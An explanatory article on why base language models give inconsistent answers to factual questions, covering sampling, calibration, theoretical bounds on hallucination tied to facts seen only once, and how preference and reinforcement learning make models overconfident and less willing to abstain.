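# Why base language models answer inconsistently, and how reinforcement learning trains them to stop saying "unknown"

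## How a language model produces an answer, and how it is trained

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Someone who asks a model the same hard factual question several times may get different answers, such as two different birth years and then a statement that the year is unknown. Base models, which have gone through only the first and longest stage of training, often behave this way. Later training, particularly reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, tends to make a model settle on one answer and stop replying "unknown", whether or not the answer is right.

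### Pretraining

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, illustrates this with the phrase "so long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. Real models do the same with far larger vocabularies.

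Pretraining sets these probabilities. Developers collect a very large amount of text, most of it from the web, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its predictions, to lower the average penalty.

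A model minimizes its average penalty by matching the frequencies in the text. Suppose a phrase continues with one word 70% of the time and with another 30% of the time. A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that assigns 0.99 to the more common word averages 1.39, because its penalty is so large when the other word appears. Pretraining therefore pushes a model to spread its probability over the possible continuations roughly as the text does, rather than to concentrate it on one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe pretraining in statistical terms as fitting a probability model to a sample of text.

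The result is a base model, which continues text. This is not quite the same as answering questions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of France and may respond by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, since one quiz question usually follows another in its training text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, continued the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly added "George W. Bush", but then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the day of the week on which 2009 began.

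The model has the knowledge, but it needs a suitable prompt to produce it. Researchers usually write the question so that an answer is the natural continuation. Jurafsky and Martin use the form "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:", after which "Charles" becomes very probable, and after "Charles", "Darwin". Adding a few solved examples before the question also helps, mostly by showing the model what sort of reply should come next. These methods make it possible to test a base model on factual questions.

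### Sampling, temperature and the answer distribution

To turn probabilities into text, the program picks the next token at random, weighted by those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the following token, and the process repeats until the program draws a special token that marks the end. A complete reply produced this way is called a sample. Because the tokens are picked at random, two samples can differ even when the model and the question are the same.

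A setting known as the temperature controls how random the picking is. The model first computes a raw score for each token, and the program divides every score by the temperature τ before converting the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

where uᵢ is the raw score of token i. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay as pretraining left them. Lower values favour the front-runner. In the four-word example that Jurafsky and Martin work through, the 0.44 on "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1. At a temperature of 10 the four words come out almost level, between 0.23 and 0.27. As the temperature approaches zero, the procedure turns into greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and therefore returns the same text every time.

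Most answers take several tokens, so the probability of an answer is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. The same answer can also be worded in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) draw many samples at temperature 1 and have another language model reduce each one to a short standard form, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer. The shares of samples that give each answer are an estimate of the model's answer distribution, meaning the probabilities of its different answers to a question regardless of phrasing. With 100 samples, an answer whose true probability is 30% will usually turn up between 21 and 39 times.

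In a hypothetical example, someone repeatedly asks a base model for the birth year of an obscure person, at temperature 1. The model answers year A in 30% of the samples, year B in 20%, year C in 10%, and "unknown" in 40%.

Even before any further training, the sampling method affects which answer a user would see here. If each reply were a single token, halving the temperature would raise "unknown" from 40% to 53%, leave A at 30%, and cut B to 13% and C to 3%. Greedy decoding would return "unknown" every time. A tester who saw only that output would conclude that the model declines the question, and would not know that three different years together had 60% of the probability. Neither method changes the model's weights. Temperature adjusts the probabilities when the model is used, whereas training changes the raw scores, for this question and for others like it.

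### Answers, hedges and abstentions

An abstention is a reply, such as "unknown", that gives no answer. A plain answer gives only a year. A hedged answer, such as "possibly 1931, though I'm not certain", gives a year and expresses doubt about it.

Researchers draw these lines in different places. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention research by Wen, Yao and colleagues, treats abstention as a spectrum. At one end, the model flatly refuses. Further along are partial abstentions, in which the model says it cannot answer but then offers a possible answer anyway. The survey also counts refusals of harmful requests and replies that lay out several views without choosing one. For a question about a birth year, the relevant kind is abstention due to lack of knowledge.

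Replies that fall between a plain answer and an abstention are hard to grade. Kalai and colleagues sort replies into correct, incorrect and abstaining, a scheme they concede is deliberately simple, and it has no good place for "I would guess". Grading only the year in a hedged answer is easy, but it discards the doubt the reply expressed. Some replies also express doubt that has no effect on the rest of the answer. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a reply, adapted from a public training dataset, to the question of whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. It opens with "I don't really know" and then asserts that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies". A grader who went by the opening words alone would count it as an abstention.

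### Accuracy, hallucination and calibration

Accuracy is the percentage of test questions that a model answers correctly, so an abstention lowers it as much as a mistake does. If A is the right year, the base model in the example answers correctly in 30% of its samples, answers incorrectly in another 30% (B and C together), and abstains in 40%. A model that never abstained and was wrong 70% of the time would also have an accuracy of 30%.

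Accuracy in that comparison doesn't show the number of hallucinations, which are plausible false statements presented as fact. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none answered "I don't know". Some writers, such as Türkoğlu (2026) in *Large Language Models*, also count claims that go beyond the documents a model is given as hallucinations, which is the sense that matters for summaries. When a model is asked for a birth year without any documents, its answer is a hallucination if the year is false.

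Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for forecasts of 20%, 50% or 90%. Calibration can only be judged over many days, because a single dry day after a 70% forecast is compatible with good forecasting.

A model can also be calibrated and know very little. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

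A natural measure of a language model's confidence is agreement, the share of samples that give the most common answer. If the most common answer is right for about 70% of the questions on which about 70% of the samples agree, the model is calibrated at that level. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models often are. Abstentions complicate this measure. In the birth-year example, year A has 30% of all the samples but half of those that name a year, and it isn't obvious which figure should count as the model's confidence in A.

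Unlike the forecaster, who states the 70%, a base model sampled once typically gives just a year. The answer reads the same whether that year had 30% of the probability or 95%. To see the model's confidence, a user would have to draw many samples, which ordinary users never do. A hedge can express some of that confidence, but only if training has made the model's hedges correspond to its probabilities.

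### Post-training

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, and it turns a base model into an assistant. It has three main methods.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on example questions paired with good replies, which it learns to imitate. In preference training, a human or another model judges which of two replies to the same question is better, and the training makes replies like the better one more probable. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the question is "What is malaria?", the preferred reply explains the disease, and the rejected reply is "I don't know what malaria is." Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers needs questions with known solutions, such as mathematics problems. The model generates several attempts, a program scores each one, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the better-scoring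 attempts more probable.

Developers usually apply the methods in that order, though they can skip steps. Türkoğlu describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with automatic checks and no prior supervised fine-tuning. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. A relatively small amount of extra training can change a model considerably. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning for the related model DeepSeek-R1 took 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. He adds that reinforcement learning's share of the computing has grown since then.

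Supervised fine-tuning, like pretraining, compares the model's probabilities with a given text one token at a time, whereas reinforcement learning grades a whole reply sampled from the model. An answer can be rewarded only if the model samples it, and answers it samples often have more chances to be rewarded. The quality of the grade also depends on the grader. Verma points out that a checking program can't be swayed by flattery but may still check the wrong thing.

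In the birth-year example, where the model gives 30%, 20% and 10% to three years and 40% to "unknown", more pretraining would help if the new text stated the person's birth year. Otherwise, there is little reason to expect it to help the model find the right one. The effect of supervised fine-tuning would depend on the example replies. "Unknown" should become less likely if their writers gave a year for every question of this sort, and more likely if they wrote "I don't know" for obscure people. The effect of preference training would depend on whether the judges preferred a confident year to an admission of not knowing. The effect of reinforcement learning would depend largely on the score for an abstention. Many schemes give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and under those the 40% on "unknown" tends to shrink toward zero. That probability could spread over all three years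 in proportion or go mostly to one of them, which may not be the right one.

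## Why a base model's samples disagree

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek's chat app to ask DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn. DeepSeek-V3 is a post-trained chat model, so its answers illustrate the problem but are not evidence about base models. Still, they fit the simplest explanation for disagreement between samples, which is that the model never learned the fact.

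### Facts that the training text seldom or never states

Suppose a model's training text contains nothing about a person's birthday. If the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, its penalty is 5.9 whichever date is right. If it puts 90% on one arbitrary date and spreads the rest evenly, its average penalty is 8.2, because that date is nearly always wrong. Pretraining therefore trains the model towards the even spread. Three samples from that spread would all differ more than 99% of the time. Most cases are less extreme. For example, a person's name and occupation may suggest when they lived, so a few dozen birth years share most of the probability.

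Performance also falls non-linearly as facts become rarer, and the failures are often hallucinated answers, according to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026). However, *LMEnt* (2025) followed facts through pretraining and found that models forget some of what they learn, and that a fact's frequency alone did not determine whether a model learned or forgot it.

### The "is it valid?" problem

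There is also a mathematical argument that a well-trained base model must make errors of this kind. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an early version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The 2025 preprint and its 2026 successor in *Nature* generalize it by comparing producing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true.

Take all the plausible statements of one kind, such as "this person's birthday is 3 July". Each is either valid or an error, and the training text contains only valid ones. Now imagine a test that draws half its items from the same source as the training text and half at random from the errors. The task is to label each item as valid or not. A language model can do this with the probabilities it already has, by labelling a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove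 that

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a sample from the model is an error. The misclassification rate is the share of test items the model labels wrongly, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of mislabelling an item. In one, the model gives an error a probability above the threshold and so labels it valid. That error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, because the errors make up half of the test in equal parts. But the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice as much.

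The model may also give valid statements probabilities below the threshold. Suppose such statements make up 20% of the training distribution, and therefore 10% of the test. A calibrated model gives about 20% of its probability to statements below the threshold. Valid statements can account for little of this, since there are at most |V| of them, each with probability at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 20% must therefore go to errors, so the error rate is again about twice the misclassified statements' share of the test.

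The bound is nearly exact for the unknown birthday. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date invalid. Its only mistake is the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 99.7%, and the actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

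The argument needs only a weak form of calibration. The total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold should match their share of the training distribution, and δ is the difference between the two. Even a model that has learned nothing and gives every statement the same probability has a δ of zero.

Pretraining tends to close this gap. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up by a common factor would lower its average penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which the penalty changes with that factor. Once small adjustments no longer help, δ should therefore be close to zero, as long as the model is flexible enough to rescale the probabilities this way. Base models have generally been well calibrated when measured.

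### Arbitrary facts and the singleton rate

Birthdays follow no pattern that would let a model infer one person's from another's. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove a more specific result, the arbitrary-facts theorem. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a list of options and independently of other questions. The training text sometimes answers a question and sometimes abstains, and both count as valid.

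A singleton is a question that the training text answers exactly once. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ (singleton rate) − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a question, or 364 for birthdays. The authors' example is a singleton rate of 20%, from which they conclude that a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. With a billion training examples, the two middle terms take off one percentage point, so a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 19% of the time. With only a million examples they take off 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum drops to about 8%.

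Facts that the training text states only once, called singletons, give an estimate of how many facts it never states, so they matter even if a model could memorize them. The method goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If one training example is removed at random, its answer will be missing from the rest of the text exactly when the example is a singleton. So if 20% of the examples are singletons, about 20% of new examples should concern a birthday that the text never gave.

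The errors are about people whose birthdays never appeared in the training text, and the number of singletons only indicates how many such people to expect. The proof in Kalai and colleagues' supplement relies on this. Training can't depend on a date that the text never gave, so the mathematics is the same if those dates are chosen at random after training ends, in which case no training method could do better than chance on them.

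The theorem does not imply that a model must make errors on facts that recur in the training text. Almost every country's capital appears there many times, so the singleton rate for capitals is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. The same is true of Einstein's birthday.

### Why "I don't know" in the text does not remove the errors

Including plenty of abstentions in the training text would not fix this, because the theorem already allows for them. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that comes close to the lowest possible error rate. It memorizes every answer that the text gives. For a question that the text never answers, it abstains as often as writers generally would, and otherwise picks an option at random. If writers leave such a question open 40% of the time, the model replies "I don't know" in 40% of its samples and names a random date, which is nearly always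 wrong, in the other 60%.

More abstentions in the training text would make the model guess less often, but it would stop guessing only if writers never answered such questions. Writers abstain when they don't know the answer, but a model that imitates how often they abstain isn't checking whether it knows the answer itself.

A system can easily avoid all errors by replying "I don't know" to everything, or by looking up a fixed set of questions in a database and abstaining on the rest. The bound implies that any such system must be miscalibrated if validity is hard to judge, because an error rate of zero is then possible only if δ is large. In the example with 40% abstentions, a model that always abstains puts all its probability on a reply that the text gives 40% of the time, so δ is 60%. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable for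 language models. Their result applies to models that match the distribution of their training text, as base models roughly do.

Miscalibration doesn't make a model truthful, however. A model that gave 1 January as everyone's birthday would be badly miscalibrated and almost always wrong. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved within Kalai and Vempala's framework that any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training data will almost certainly produce errors, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data doesn't by itself remove these errors.

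### The theorem's assumptions and real text

The theorems assume that the training text contains no falsehoods, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the questions in training resemble those that users later ask. Kalai and colleagues argue that dropping these simplifying assumptions would, if anything, raise the error rate. For example, real text contains mistakes that a model can copy.

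Dropping the assumption that facts are arbitrary, by contrast, can lower the error rate. Kalai and Vempala's proof treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, though they allowed that the messiness of the real world might reduce the minimum. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that in science some unseen statements are much more plausible than others. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects, and counted how often the models found correct answers that the training text could not have contained. Models whose training data had more facts stated only once made more of these discoveries. By their analysis, if each plausible candidate has an even chance of being true, a model should make about one discovery for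 every hallucination among those candidates. A birth year is only partly arbitrary, since a person's career narrows it down, but seldom to a single year.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the predictions in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts stated once (singletons) rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%, half the increase that the singleton rate alone would suggest. The models also became more miscalibrated as singletons became more common, and the theorem allows a lower error rate when a model is more miscalibrated.

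Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models miscalibrated. They trained T5-Small, a small language model, on fictional biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training. Hallucinations fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucinations, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8–10%. The experiments support the general relationship, but its strength varied so much between models and datasets that Miao and Kearns advise against using the formula to predict exact rates. They used small models and artificial data, so the numbers are weak evidence about large base models.

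The theory has more trouble explaining invented references to books and articles, which have been among the best-known hallucinations. Publications tend to appear in many places, such as web pages, CVs and other papers, so few should be singletons. Something other than missing facts must therefore cause many of these errors. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a minimum hallucination rate.

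### Models too weak for the task

A model can also fail to store or use information that was in its training text. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked about 8,900 replies against library databases. Larger models gave more accurate references, and all models did better on topics with more published work. In the 16 models analysed most closely, these two factors explained 60% of the variation in quality. The researchers suggest that a model stores many facts in overlapping form, so it can recall a fact only if that fact's signal is stronger than the interference from the others. More mentions would strengthen the signal, and a larger model would have less interference. The data fit this explanation but don't rule out others.

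Sometimes a model's design prevents it from identifying the right answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an older type that predicts each word from only the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". In both cases its only input is "out of". If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. Training penalizes it least when it gives each ending a 50% probability, so its samples will disagree too.

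Modern models can take in thousands of words at once but still fail at some simple tasks. In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and two other chatbots gave answers as high as 6 and 7. A likely reason is that the model receives the word as tokens, perhaps D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. A similar model had the necessary knowledge, so this failure differs from not knowing a birthday.

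Tokens may not be the whole explanation. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) notes that a model could in principle store the number of Ds in each token and add them up. *CharBench* (2025), a test on which models averaged 50.3%, found that performance depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the word was split. By November 2025 the leading chatbots could count the Rs in "strawberry", a well-known test question, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows them failing on a misspelling with an extra R and on invented words.

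A model that is bad at a task doesn't always give inconsistent answers. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested small open models on letter counting and found that they scored around 33%, little better than chance. The Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts. The Gemma and Qwen models nearly always gave the same number, usually 1, so their consistency alone would have wrongly suggested that they could count.

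### Training text that contradicts itself

Samples can also disagree because the training text contains conflicting claims. If half of the sources give one birth year for a person and half give another, a model that matches the text will assign each year a probability of about 50%.

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) deliberately trained models on conflicting facts. They wrote biographies of 2,000 fictional people and, for 1,000 of them, added a second biography with a different university or employer. They then continued pretraining four small models on the whole set. GPT-2 XL gave an average probability of 0.43 to one version and 0.41 to the other, and the other three models split just as evenly. When the same models were trained on only one version, they gave it an average probability between 0.60 and 0.66. These are averages over many people, so the split for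 a particular person may have been less even.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found that small models trained on conflicting data had at most a modest preference for the truth. He trained them on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution 50%. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million weights, gave it 59%, and smaller models showed no preference. When the errors all followed the same false rule, the correct solution got 49%. If larger models behave similarly, scattered misprints of a birth year should do less harm than one wrong year that many websites have copied.

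Two conflicting sources can produce two likely answers, whereas a missing fact tends to produce many answers, each with a low probability. In the birth-year example, the percentages alone don't show whether the model read two or three conflicting claims or made an informed guess.

### Wording and examples in the prompt

Wording changes the answer distribution, so people who phrase a question differently may get different answers even if the model is fairly consistent for each of them. It can't explain why two samples from the same prompt differ. Pham and colleagues tested five phrasings of each question about the people with conflicting biographies. For between 49% and 69% of these people, depending on the model, the most probable answer was the first version under one phrasing and the second version under another.

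A model's answer can also depend on the direction of the question. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found that models recognize a fact more readily when it goes from a common name to a rare one than the other way round. For example, a model might link a famous actor to his little-known mother but fail to link the mother to her son.

Solved examples in a prompt also affect the answer. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how sentences placed before a question changed the probability of the reply in Llama-3.1-8B and other models. Even false statements had an effect, and some made the correct answer more likely. A base model's answer distribution therefore depends on the prompt, and changing the examples may change it.

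### Random sampling and greedy decoding

All of this disagreement exists in the model's probabilities before the program picks a token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that sampling at temperature 1 reproduces the model's distribution over whole replies exactly. If the model gives an answer a probability of 99%, almost all samples will agree on it. Because the program picks tokens at random, the model will still occasionally get a question wrong that it nearly always gets right.

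Greedy decoding removes this randomness, which can improve accuracy. Suppose a calibrated model assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three answers. A random sample will be right 38% of the time, because the model often picks a less likely answer, while the most likely answer will be right 50% of the time. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) proves that, under a condition on calibration, greedy decoding is the best strategy for questions about images. *Transcendence* (2024) compares low-temperature sampling to a majority vote among the people whose behaviour a model has learned to imitate. If those people make different mistakes, the vote can outperform every one of them.

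The improvement comes entirely from making better use of the probabilities the model already had. When the model has no information about a birthday, the date with a slightly higher probability is right about once in 365 times, the same as a random date. Greedy decoding only makes the model repeat the same wrong date, which could make a user think it knows the birthday. The models in Smith and colleagues' main analysis still invented references at a temperature of 0. The conflicting biographies also show that disagreement remains, since rephrasing often changed the most probable answer.

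Greedy decoding can even miss the model's most likely reply, because it picks the most likely token at each step. In the birth-year example, "unknown" has a probability of 40%, more than any single year. Suppose that years A, B and C all begin with the token "19". That token then has 60%, the combined probability of the three years, so greedy decoding picks it over "unknown" and then completes year A. The user would see year A every time, although the model gives it only 30%, less than it gives "unknown".

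## What agreement between samples reveals

Drawing many samples shows roughly how probable each answer is under the model, while greedy decoding returns only one answer. For a base model, the share of samples that agree on an answer is often a good estimate of the probability that the answer is right, although nobody trained the model to provide one. Post-training tends to make this estimate less accurate, and it can be poor even for base models.

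### Measuring agreement against accuracy

Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple measured the link on open-ended questions. Earlier research had mostly used multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token (A, B, C or D) whose probability researchers can read directly.

For each question, the team put five solved examples in the prompt and drew 50 samples at temperature 1. A second language model grouped the replies by meaning, so "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" counted as the same answer. For most math questions, a simple program extracted the final result instead. The team took the largest group's answer as the model's answer and the level of agreement as its confidence.

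The team did this for up to 10,000 questions per question set and compared agreement with accuracy. The calibration error is roughly the average gap between agreement and accuracy among questions with similar agreement. An error of 0.02 means a gap of about two percentage points. A model that gives the same answer in all 50 samples for each question, but is right on 40% of the questions, has an error of about 0.6.

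More than 650 experiments covered base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights. The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia), SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models of the time), GSM8K (school mathematics) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics). The prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

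The calibration errors of one model, Qwen3-8B, on OpenMathInstruct-2 give an idea of the range:

| Style of answer | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.017 | 0.947 |
| Full sentence | 0.031 | 0.507 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.203 | 0.126 |

When the base model answered directly, its agreement was within about three points of its accuracy. An error of 0.947 is only possible if a model gives nearly the same answer every time and is nearly always wrong. That figure may be partly an artefact, because Qwen models often reasoned step by step even when asked for only the final answer. The researchers discarded those long replies, so the remaining ones may be unrepresentative. They did not filter the full-sentence replies this way, and the error there was still 0.507.

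### Why pretraining produces calibration

Pretraining never compares the agreement between a model's samples with the model's accuracy, so it isn't obvious why the two should match. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation that starts with a model whose most common answer is right only 60% of the time on questions where 70% of its samples agree.

A simple rule would lower this model's average penalty. Whenever agreement is 70%, multiply the probability of every reply in the largest group by 0.64, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The group's share drops to 60%. The part of the penalty that depends on the split between this group and all other answers falls from 0.696 to 0.673, even though the model has learned no new facts. In general, the rule changes the probability p(z) of a reply z to

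p′(z) = p(z) × exp(τ(c)) / Z if z is in the largest group, and p(z) / Z otherwise

where c is the agreement on that question, τ(c) is the adjustment for that level of agreement, and Z rescales the total to 1.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this form would lower its average penalty. At τ = 0, where there is no adjustment, the penalty changes with τ at a rate equal to agreement minus accuracy. If agreement exceeds accuracy, a slightly negative τ lowers the penalty, and if agreement is below accuracy, a slightly positive τ does. If the two are equal, no adjustment of any size lowers the penalty, because the penalty is a convex function of τ and is therefore lowest where its slope is zero. Kalai and colleagues' argument that δ should be close to zero has the same form, but it concerns the probabilities of statements rather than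 of groups of replies.

The next step is to assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Theory only partly supports this, but it seems plausible because developers monitor the penalty on text held back from training and stop before it starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers care more about the error rate and often train past that point, which may be why some image classifiers are badly overconfident.

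The rule also has to be easy to learn, which is difficult because the model writes one token at a time. If the largest group is "Paris", for example, a reply that opens with that word is sure to end up in the group, so that opening should become less likely. A reply that opens with "The" could still name any city, so its first token should stay about as likely as before, and the adjustment should come when the model gets to the name. This requires the model to predict at each point how likely it is to end up saying Paris, but not whether Paris is the right answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given those predictions, the adjusted token probabilities take only a small extra calculation.

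They tested this condition on five Qwen2.5 base models, using school mathematics problems. They added a small set of trainable weights to each model and trained it to state, immediately after the question, the final answers that the original model would give. The original model was well calibrated when these predictions were close to its actual answer distribution. Both the predictions and the calibration were poor when the original model reasoned step by step, and when the smallest model answered in full sentences. These results support the condition but don't prove it, because they cover only 15 combinations of model and answer style on one question set. The test is practical because it can predict calibration without the correct answers.

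### Base models that answer directly

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer without reasoning first, and nearly all of them were, whether they replied with a phrase or a sentence. Even models with fewer than a billion weights were well calibrated, because although they were wrong more often, their samples also disagreed more often. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that larger base models were better calibrated, but Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend when they measured confidence by agreement between samples.

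The result covers only the most common answer. In the birth-year example, year B has 20% of the probability, but the theory doesn't guarantee that second-place answers with a 20% share are right 20% of the time. Calibration for every possible answer would be a much stronger property, and Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect it to hold in general.

Abstentions also cause problems for this method. In the birth-year example, "unknown" is the largest group, so it would be taken as the model's answer and marked wrong. The solved examples in the prompts always give an answer, which discourages such replies. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that agreement on a substantive answer is informative in base models, but much less evidence about how to interpret a mixture of answers and abstentions.

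### Calibration after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows the effect of post-training in two histograms based on part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Each groups the options A to D by the probability that GPT-4 gave them and plots how often the options in each group were correct. The pretrained model's bars lie close to the diagonal that marks perfect calibration, but the post-trained model's do not, and the caption states that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The two versions scored equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, so it is unlikely that GPT-4 simply knew less after post-training.

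These histograms used the probability of a single token rather than agreement between samples, and OpenAI did not separate the effects of the different kinds of post-training. More recent results look similar. *DiCal* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B was well calibrated on MMLU before post-training, but several post-trained versions were clearly overconfident.

To find out which stage of training was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, and one that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better.

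This fits the theory. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same penalty as pretraining, so the argument about reweighting still applies. DPO trains a model to widen the gap between the probabilities of a preferred reply and a rejected one. If the model ends up giving an answer 95% of the time when that answer is right only 60% of the time, nothing in the DPO objective corrects this. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a model to stay calibrated after preference training, though it doesn't rule it out.

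However, supervised fine-tuning may do some harm. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a series of Llama versions and found that supervised fine-tuning had already concentrated the model's probabilities. Preference training then widened the top answer's lead, even when that answer was wrong.

They also tested whether the chat format caused these confident errors. On 22,267 factual questions, the base version of Mistral-7B gave 63 wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%. The post-trained version gave 1,630 in its normal chat format and 864 with the same plain prompt as the base model, so the format accounts for just under half of the increase. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes another effect of the format. Post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier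 reply than when the user supplies it.

The Mistral comparison did not include reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, but *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports an experiment that did. A right-or-wrong reward raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on mathematics but also its average confidence. The model was already overconfident, and a measure of its overconfidence rose modestly, from 0.312 to 0.362.

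An overconfident model can still help identify which answers to trust. Suppose its answers are right 70% of the time when agreement is 95%, and 40% of the time when agreement is 85%. Both confidence levels are far too high, but it still makes sense to check the answers at 85% first. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) similarly found that, after reinforcement learning, confidence in finished chains of reasoning still helped separate correct ones from incorrect ones, and filtering by confidence improved the combined answer.

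### Step-by-step reasoning

On the two mathematics sets, even base models that were calibrated when they answered immediately became underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often appeared in only a modest share of the samples. For example, a model might reach the correct answer in 45% of its samples and make different mistakes in the others. Its agreement would then be 45%, although its most common answer is right nearly every time.

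We would expect this from the theory, since a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it, which is also why reasoning is useful. Results were less uniform for post-trained models that reasoned step by step, which were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems in OpenMathInstruct-2.

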